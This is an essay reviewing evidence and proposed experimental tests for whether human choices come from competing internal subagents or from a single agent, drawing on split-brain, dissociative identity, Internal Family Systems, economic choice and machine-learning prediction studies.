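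The review proposes asking each hemisphere to pick freely among four options by imagining something, then decoding both choices from brain scans. Two independent deciders choosing at random would match about a quarter of the time. A low match rate would be good evidence of two deciders, but they could still have identical preferences, just as two people who agree about everything may pick different random numbers.

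### Hands in conflict

Conflicts between the hands look more like a struggle between agents. A psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning (2024) describes patients whose left hand unbuttoned a shirt while the right buttoned it, or returned groceries to the shelf after the right had put them in the cart. In 1945 the neurologist Andrew Akelaitis noted an apparent conflict between what a patient wanted to do and what he did.

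Only a few patients have this problem, and usually only for a while after surgery. Most behave normally in everyday life and say they feel unchanged. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that patients experience the hand as disobedient and do not report another personality taking control.

Undoing a button could be a familiar movement that the right hemisphere starts at the sight of a shirt. To show that the right hemisphere was pursuing a goal, researchers would need to see the left hand adapt. If the hand consistently rejected one shirt, and found a new way to do so when the patient blocked the first, that would suggest a preference, though undoing whatever the other hand does would still not be negotiation.

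### Memory between identities

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, experience two or more distinct identities and report gaps in memory. An identity may have its own name, age and tastes, and may say it knows nothing about what another has done. The disorder seems to fit the subagent hypothesis better than a hand that moves against a person's intentions does.

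In 2003 Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested whether memories really fail to pass between identities. Thirty-one patients learned words in one identity, and the researchers tested their memory in another. Twenty-one said they remembered nothing of the learning session. Yet the patients' recall and recognition scores were no different from those of ordinary volunteers.

In 2012 Huntjens, Bruno Verschuere and Richard McNally tested personal memories, since forgetting one's own past might matter more than forgetting a list of neutral words. They compared 11 patients with dissociative identity disorder, 27 ordinary volunteers and 23 people who pretended to have the disorder. They measured reaction times because people tend to respond differently to details they recognise, even when they deny knowing them. The patients' reaction times showed that they recognised personal details that their current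 identity claimed not to remember.

The patients may have been sincere, since a person can feel that a memory belongs to someone else or be unable to recall it deliberately. But the results show that a strong sense of an inner barrier can be a poor guide to what it blocks. They do not show whether the identities have different goals, since subagents could share one memory and still compete over what to do. To find out, researchers would have to offer each identity the same choices repeatedly and check whether its preferences were stable.

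Researchers also disagree about where the identities come from. According to the trauma model, which Constance Dalenberg and colleagues defended in a 2012 review, severe childhood trauma contributes to dissociation, and in extreme cases memories and feelings fail to form a single sense of self. According to the sociocognitive model, which Nicholas Spanos set out in 1994, people learn from therapists, books and films to understand their troubles in terms of multiple identities. They need not be pretending, because they come to experience these identities as real.

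In 2012 Simone Reinders and colleagues scanned 11 patients while they listened to accounts of painful memories, and compared them with 18 people who acted out two identities. The patients' brain activity and heart rate differed between identities in ways that the actors did not reproduce. This is evidence against simple play-acting, but weaker evidence against Spanos's view, because a role that someone has lived for years could affect the body in ways that a recently rehearsed one does not.

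If Spanos is right about dissociative identity disorder, a person can acquire a vivid identity without having had a corresponding subagent beforehand. On the trauma model, the identities result from an unusual childhood, and people without one may have nothing similar. Both explanations could be partly right, but in any case the disorder gives little reason to think that everyone contains competing agents.

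### A conversation with a part

The family therapist Richard Schwartz began developing Internal Family Systems (IFS) in the 1980s. This therapy assumes that everyone has parts. Some, called exiles, carry painful memories and feelings. Others, called protectors, try to keep that pain out of awareness by avoiding anything that might provoke it or by distracting the person once she feels it. Schwartz also believes that everyone has a calm and compassionate Self that can lead the parts.

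Suppose the consultant sees an IFS therapist because she scrolls on her phone when she should be writing her report. The therapist asks her to notice where in her body she feels the urge, and how she feels towards it. If she hates it, the therapist treats the hatred as another part and asks it to step back. The consultant then asks the urge what it fears would happen if it stopped. Perhaps it occurs to her that she would finish the report and her boss would ridicule it, as a teacher once ridiculed her. She asks the urge, which IFS calls a protector, for permission to approach that memory. She then imagines comforting the child she was, and asks the protector whether it still needs to distract her.

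This resembles a bargain, since the protector gives up some control in return for care of the exile. Neural subagents would have to make concessions of this kind, and brain studies have not found them. But the only evidence for this concession is the consultant's own account of what came to mind.

Two early randomised trials of IFS were small. Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013) assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to a nine-month IFS programme or to education about the disease. The IFS group improved more in pain and physical function. A year later they still did better on depression, self-compassion and self-assessed joint pain, but not on anxiety or disease activity. Shelley Haddock and colleagues (2017) assigned 37 female students with depression to IFS or to established treatments. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them, but a trial this small could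 easily miss one.

Larger benefits from Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy would still not show that parts exist. A child who is afraid of monsters may sleep better after her father orders them out of the cupboard. IFS clients get sympathetic attention, face memories they have avoided, and practise being less harsh with themselves, any of which might help even if each client is a single agent. If the therapy worked better with talk of parts than without it, that would show only that the description is useful. A failed trial would not show that people have no parts either, since a therapist might talk to real parts without changing anything.

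### Where reports of parts come from

Many people describe their parts in detail and are surprised by what they "hear" from them. But a therapist who asks how old a part is, or what it fears, has already assumed that the part exists and has an age and a fear. A person with a good imagination can usually answer, and the answer may feel like a discovery, much as novelists are sometimes surprised by what their characters do.

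People are also quick to explain behaviour whose causes they don't know. Bekir and colleagues asked TJ, a split-brain patient, to copy patterns with coloured blocks. She failed with her right hand and said something was wrong with her vision, then made most of the patterns easily with her left. People with intact brains make similar mistakes. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people which of two faces they found more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

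If an explanation includes a childhood memory, the memory may be wrong too. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people an invented story about their getting lost in a shopping mall as children, and about a quarter came to believe at least part of it. In 2011 and 2012, former patients sued Castlewood, an American eating disorder clinic that used IFS, alleging that its therapists had led them to false memories of abuse. The clinic denied this, and the suits did not establish that IFS was to blame. Still, a therapist who treats every image as testimony from a part has little protection against such errors. Talking to parts could also be risky for someone with psychosis, who may already struggle to tell her own thoughts from other people's voices.

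Reports of parts can still be informative. If the consultant repeatedly says that she fears ridicule, she may well be right, and a therapist could check whether she procrastinates less when nobody will read her work. If she does, that would support her explanation of the behaviour, but it would not show that the fear belongs to a separate agent.

### Protectors and everyday conflict

Kaj Sotala has made the fullest attempt to turn such reports into a theory of ordinary inner conflict. In his model, a planning subagent looks for the best course of action, while protectors watch for situations like ones that went badly before and override the planner when they detect one. A protector can cause new problems, and the mind may respond by adding another protector.

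His example is a man called Eric, who learned as a child that it was dangerous to disagree with people. One protector makes him agree to every request. As an adult he takes on far too much, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for something. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Each protector prevents something it treats as a disaster, even though Eric's behaviour looks self-defeating.

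Sotala connects this with a theory of how the basal ganglia help select actions. Different systems send "bids" for or against an action, and the strongest combination wins. Protectors' bids carry extra weight. A person therefore fails to do what she thinks best when other systems outbid those that favour it. She can change if her mind as a whole becomes confident enough that the new behaviour is better, no heavily weighted protector blocks it, and her circumstances give her enough opportunity to try it.

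This explains why good advice often fails, and why it may help to revisit the experience that made an action seem dangerous. But weighted bids are hard to distinguish from one agent weighing pros and cons, and Sotala himself compares the process to an implicit calculation of expected utility. The subsystems he describes also often disagree about what will happen, as when one predicts that refusing a request will be dangerous and another predicts that it will be safe. A person with one utility function can also be uncertain about whether refusing is safe.

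The model can also explain too much. Eric might be exhausted simply because he has taken on too much work. If a theorist can add a protector for every symptom, as others can add a subagent for every inconsistent choice, no behaviour would count against the theory. A reader suggested to Sotala that the brain might act automatically on hidden beliefs and goals, and that subagents might be only the visible effects. Sotala found this very plausible and did not know how to test it against his own version.

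Another objection is that the language of negotiation makes a person's wants sound like opponents. The consultant wants to do good work and to avoid humiliation. If she treats the second want as an intruder, she may try to defeat it and never look for an option that serves both, such as showing a rough draft to a friend first. Defenders of the bargaining model can reply that negotiators often look for such options, and that IFS encourages people to treat every part kindly. But if the conflict disappears once she thinks of the friend, she may have been a single agent all along and just not yet found the option she liked best.

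## Tests that could decide the question

Most of the evidence from people's choices fits both a committee of subagents and a single agent with some addition, such as loss aversion or a switching cost. A fair test must prevent theorists from adjusting either account after they see the choices. They should fix the number of subagents in advance because, as Ambrus and Rozen showed, a theory with enough subagents can usually explain any pattern of choices. They should also specify how the subagents reach a decision and which features of a person's past count as part of her present situation. Then they can estimate the subagents' utilities from one set of choices and use them to predict another.

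The single-utility account has to meet the same standard. If a theorist estimates from one set of choices that switching costs a person $1, the theorist can't then raise that to $3 to explain her next refusal. New choices also show whether an extra subagent is needed, since it may improve the fit to past choices but will help predict new ones only if it captures something lasting about how the person chooses.

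### A package test

The package test proposed here uses offers that subagents disagree about when made separately but agree about when combined. Suppose a woman has one subagent that cares mostly about work and another that cares mostly about treats. The work subagent values a notebook at $6 and a box of chocolates at $3, and the treat subagent values them the other way round. An experimenter offers her each item for $4.

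Swapping $4 for a box of chocolates raises the treat subagent's utility by 2 and lowers the work subagent's by 1. Swapping $4 for a notebook raises the work subagent's utility by 2 and lowers the treat subagent's by 1. A committee in which each subagent has a veto refuses either swap on its own but accepts both together, because each subagent then gains 1. It still refuses two boxes of chocolates for $8, because the treat subagent would gain 4 but the work subagent would lose 2.

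Now suppose a single agent values each item at $5, so she gains $1 by buying one for $4. If each decision to buy takes effort she would pay $1.50 to avoid, she refuses an item sold on its own but accepts either package, because the $2 gain exceeds $1.50. If each item takes that much effort, a package takes $3 worth and she refuses both packages.

| Offer | Change for work and treat subagents | Veto committee | Single agent, cost per decision | Single agent, cost per item |
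|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates for $4 (X) | (−1, +2) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Notebook for $4 (Y) | (+2, −1) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Both for $8 (X and Y) | (+1, +1) | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Two boxes of chocolates for $8 (X twice) | (−2, +4) | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

People make mistakes, so one round of offers would not be enough. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people reversed a firm preference 14% of the time. At that rate, her answer about two boxes of chocolates would favour either the correct account or the cost-per-decision account by 86 to 14, about 6 to 1. Three matching answers would raise this to about 230 to 1 if her mistakes were independent. The experimenter would have to mix the repeated offers with other offers so that she didn't just repeat an answer she remembered.

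A more serious problem is that a single agent may refuse the second box of chocolates because one is enough for her. She may also value the notebook and the chocolates more together than separately. Either preference could lead her to give the same answers as a committee of subagents, so the experimenter also needs to find out how she values the items before offering packages.

### Estimating the subagents' utilities

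As with Knetsch's chocolate bars, a veto committee will pay at most its lowest member's valuation and sell for no less than its highest member's. If the woman would pay at most $3 for a notebook and would sell one for no less than $6, a committee of two must contain one subagent that values it at $3 and another that values it at $6. Her buying and selling prices for the chocolates would reveal two more valuations, but not whether the subagent that values the notebook more also values the chocolates more.

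Her buying and selling prices for the pair show whether one subagent values both items more or the subagents have opposite tastes. If one values both items more, the pair is worth $12 to it and $6 to the other, so she buys the pair for at most $6 and sells it for at least $12. If they have opposite tastes, the pair is worth $9 to each, so she will buy or sell it at $9 and the gap between the two prices disappears.

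Single-item prices also determine what the rival accounts predict for pairs of items. A single agent might pay at most $3 for an item but demand at least $6 to sell it. If this gap arises because each decision to trade has a fixed cost, she must value the item at $4.50 and lose $1.50 per trade. She would then pay up to $7.50 for a pair of such items and sell the pair for at least $10.50. If the cost instead applies to each item, or if simple loss aversion explains the gap, the prices for the pair would be double the single-item prices, at $6 and $12.

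| Account | Pair the subagents value oppositely: buys at, sells at | Pair one subagent values more: buys at, sells at |
|---|---|---|
| Veto committee | $9, $9 | $6, $12 |
| Cost per decision | $7.50, $10.50 | $7.50, $10.50 |
| Cost per item | $6, $12 | $6, $12 |
| Simple loss aversion | $6, $12 | $6, $12 |

Prices for some pairs can then predict prices for others. Suppose the woman also buys a calculator at $3 and sells it at $6, and the gap between her buying and selling prices disappears when the experimenter pairs the chocolates with either the notebook or the calculator. If she has only two subagents, the one that values the notebook more must also value the calculator more. She should then buy the notebook and calculator together for no more than $6 and sell them for no less than $12. If the gap disappears for that pair too, two subagents can't explain her prices. This version of the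 test doesn't need a second box of chocolates, but it still assumes that having one item doesn't change the value of another.

Even a perfect result would support only the claim that people behave as if they had subagents. A person without subagents might set the same prices if she was unsure of her tastes and traded only when she was certain not to regret it. But she would have to hold the strange belief that she would value the notebook highly in exactly those cases where she would value the chocolates little.

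The test so far concerns vetoes, which need no negotiation. To test for a deal, the experimenter could offer the chocolates today and promise to offer the notebook tomorrow, each for $4. A committee that votes on one swap at a time will refuse both. If the subagents can make a deal and keep it, the work subagent will let her buy the chocolates today and the treat subagent will let her buy the notebook tomorrow. If she buys the chocolates and then refuses the notebook, the treat subagent may have broken the deal, or she may have wanted only the chocolates. A single agent who plans ahead can also accept both, so buying both would be weak evidence of a deal unless the earlier prices had favoured a committee.

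### Removing one want

An experimenter can also satisfy or suppress one want and check whether the refusals attributed to it disappear while the others remain. In the example, the treat subagent vetoes the notebook at $4, and the work subagent vetoes the chocolates at $4. Suppose the experimenter lets the woman eat as much chocolate as she likes, and the treat subagent then stops caring about any of the offers, leaving only the work subagent to decide. The woman should now buy the notebook for up to $6 instead of $3, but still refuse to pay $4 for the chocolates.

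A single agent who had eaten enough chocolate would also refuse more, but she would have no reason to pay twice as much for a notebook. A good mood might make her more generous in general, so the experimenter should include an item whose buying and selling prices were equal from the start. The committee account predicts that this item's price will not change, because both subagents already agreed on it.

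The theorist must say beforehand how much a satisfied subagent still cares about money. If the treat subagent wants to save money for tomorrow's chocolate, it will keep vetoing the notebook, and the test will come out negative even though the subagent exists. The opposite intervention, letting her finish her work, is harder to interpret. She might then pay more for chocolates because the work subagent had lost interest, or because she felt she had earned a reward.

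Researchers could help test the mechanism reading by suppressing a want inside the brain. If a drug or magnetic stimulation that affected one brain system removed exactly the refusals attributed to one subagent, that system would be a good candidate for the subagent. Researchers would still have to show that the system met the conditions for a neural subagent, because it might only supply information about treats.

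### Comparing models on large datasets

Researchers can also compare many models on a very large number of choices, instead of designing a few decisive offers. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) recorded which gamble people chose in each of 9,831 pairs. They trained neural networks on about 9,000 of these pairs and tested them on the rest. Some networks had to follow the structure of an existing theory. For example, one could learn any utility function, but had to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results.

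| Model | Problems where it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| One utility function, true probabilities | 81.41% |
| One utility function, distorted probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of two utility functions and two ways of treating probabilities | 84.15% |
| Network with no restrictions from theory | 84.81% |

One utility function in the mixture treats gains and losses alike, and the other counts losses more heavily. The weight on each function depends on both gambles, especially their largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs vary. When one gamble is clearly better, the model uses neither function and assumes a fixed chance that people will pick the worse one.

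Adding the second utility function and the other changes improved the predictions by less than two percentage points. The model also doesn't describe bargaining, because the weights on the two functions depend on the gambles and not on what would happen without an agreement. Peterson and colleagues interpret the mixture as people using different strategies for different problems. A single agent who worries more about losses in some problems than in others would make the same choices.

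A mixture can also reflect differences between people. Harrison and Rutström (2008), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, assume that two decision processes produce the choices in an experiment, and estimate both processes together with the probability that each applies. With two processes, the chance of an observed choice is

π × (its chance under the first process) + (1 − π) × (its chance under the second).

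A mixture weight of π = 0.5 could mean that half the people always use the first process, or that everyone uses it half the time. Only the second case could involve two subagents in one person. *To each their own theory* (2023) found that almost every theory tested fit some group of people best, although the mixture of theories explained the most overall. Researchers would therefore need many choices from each person to find subagents.

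*Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* (Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer, 2019) tested a model inspired by Ambrus and Rozen's work. The model gives each option several scores, which could stand for several selves' utilities, and combines them in a way that depends on which other options are available. On choices not used to fit it, the model correctly predicted the chosen flight 45.4% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the best rival model. It was only slightly ahead for hotels (31.5% against 31.3%) and news articles (38.0% against 37.7%). The main version used 24 scores, but four gave about 90% of the gain in accuracy.

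A theory with a few subagents should be able to make this kind of prediction. But the data contained very little information about the users, so it was impossible to follow one person across many choices. Menus full of expensive direct flights may come up mainly when business travellers search. If so, weights that depend on the menu could reflect who was choosing, without being evidence of conflict within any one person.

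### Centaur and the limits of prediction

A model can predict people's choices without any theory of how they choose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next one. For people it had not been trained on, it predicted better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. On average, it assigned people's actual responses a probability about 14% higher than those models did.

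Binz and his co-authors also had Centaur generate its own choices in Daw and colleagues' two-step task. Some runs looked like pure habit, some like pure planning and others like a mixture, much as people's choices do. Nobody had built separate systems for habit and planning into Centaur, so behaviour that looks like the work of two systems is weak evidence that two systems produced it.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. In one of their tasks, the first of two options paid off 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds switched after 50 rounds. A rule that repeats a person's last choice predicts most rounds well, because people seldom switch. If the rule makes the choices itself, it tends to stay with the first option after the odds have changed. When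 Centaur made the choices, it responded only weakly to the change and in some runs never switched.

The same problem could make a veto committee model look better than it is, because a model that usually predicts people will keep what they have will be right about many of the choices of anyone who rarely switches. A fair comparison would also simulate a series of choices with the committee model, then check whether it gives things up about as often as people do, and for the same offers.

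Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested whether models like Centaur only exploit patterns in earlier choices. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then hid what participants had seen and the feedback they received. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned in training and left them worse than chance, so they had not relied on earlier choices alone. Models with about a hundredth of Centaur's parameters matched it on new participants in familiar experiments, but larger models did better in unfamiliar ones.

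If such different networks predict the same choices equally well, good predictions cannot show which one resembles the brain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could do equally well on tests that compare only outputs. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur behaves implausibly when experimenters make simple changes or give it absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) notes that a model of this kind could fit data from almost any source, including non-human behaviour.

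Oh and Gobet see a more modest use for large networks, which is to estimate how predictable people's behaviour is. Suppose a committee model and a single-utility model both predict 80% of choices, and a large network predicts 81%. Neither theory then has much room to improve, and more data of the same kind are unlikely to separate them. If the single-utility model predicted only 70%, the committee model would have captured a pattern that the single-utility model missed. That would support the as-if reading, but several other rules might capture the same pattern.

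A model like Centaur might also help researchers choose which offers to test on people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that Centaur's simulated choices were useful for developing theories in a task close to its training data. Participants in that task got no feedback, and each choice was independent of the others. Path dependence means that earlier choices affect later ones, so simulated participants would be a poor substitute for people in a test of vetoes.

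### Looking for optimisers in a brain

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines testing the mechanism directly by having an AI system calculate a person's preferences from her connectome, the map of all the connections between her neurons. Finding several negotiating optimisers would support the mechanism reading, and finding only one would count against it.

Nobody has a complete map of the connections between neurons in a human brain. In 2024 researchers published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A detailed map of human brain tissue published the same year covered about one cubic millimetre, out of more than a million in the whole brain.

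A map of connections might not be enough. In 1986, researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, but the diagram alone does not determine what the worm will do. The effect of a connection can depend on hormones and other chemicals, and hunger can change an animal's choices without changing its wiring. The AI would need enough information to simulate a working brain in many situations.

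A test would need a definition of an optimiser, because any system maximises something if the theorist may invent a function that gives the highest value to whatever the system does. A stricter definition might require that one ranking of outcomes predict what a part of the brain does across many situations, and that the part find another way to its preferred outcome when the experimenter blocks the usual one. This definition would exclude reflexes but include parts that plan.

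Dividing a network into optimisers is harder still. Suppose a network always takes the action with the highest value of 2a + b, where a is progress on a report and b is rest. One could describe it as a part that maximises 2a and another that maximises b, as a part that maximises a and another that maximises a + b, or as a single optimiser. All three descriptions predict the same actions. To choose between them, the AI would have to silence some neurons in a simulation and see whether the rest still pursued a recognisable goal.

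A commenter on Wentworth's essay raises a related difficulty. If a part of the mind counts as an agent only because that description is useful, the same may be true of the part's own parts, so there might be no natural number of subagents. The AI's definition would need a rule for when to stop dividing and a way to distinguish negotiation from simply adding signals.

Researchers could first test a definition on artificial networks, such as Dulberg and colleagues' single and modular learners. If it didn't distinguish between the two, it would not deserve much trust when applied to a brain.

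### What each account predicts

Except where noted, the rows below use the example of the woman with a work subagent and a treat subagent. The single-agent predictions assume that her desire for treats doesn't affect how much she values a notebook.

| Observation | Veto committee | One utility function with a switching cost | One utility function with loss aversion | Habit or limited attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
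| Offers to swap A for B, and B for A | Refuses both if the subagents disagree | Refuses both if the values are close | Refuses both unless one is worth far more | Refuses both if she is used to what she has or ignores the offer |
| Gap between buying and selling prices for chocolates and a notebook together | Disappears | Same as for one item, or double | Double | No definite prediction |
| She has eaten all the chocolate she wants | Pays more for a notebook | Pays the same for a notebook | Pays the same for a notebook | Pays the same for a notebook |
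| A large payment for a tiny risk to a forest | Refuses if one subagent cares only about the forest | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts if she considers the offer |
| She has to compare the options before keeping what she has | Goes on refusing | Goes on refusing if switching still costs her something | Goes on refusing | Refuses less often if she had overlooked the alternative |
| Simulation of a complete human brain | Several optimisers that can block changes, on the mechanism reading | One optimiser | One optimiser | Many processes, some of which rank nothing |
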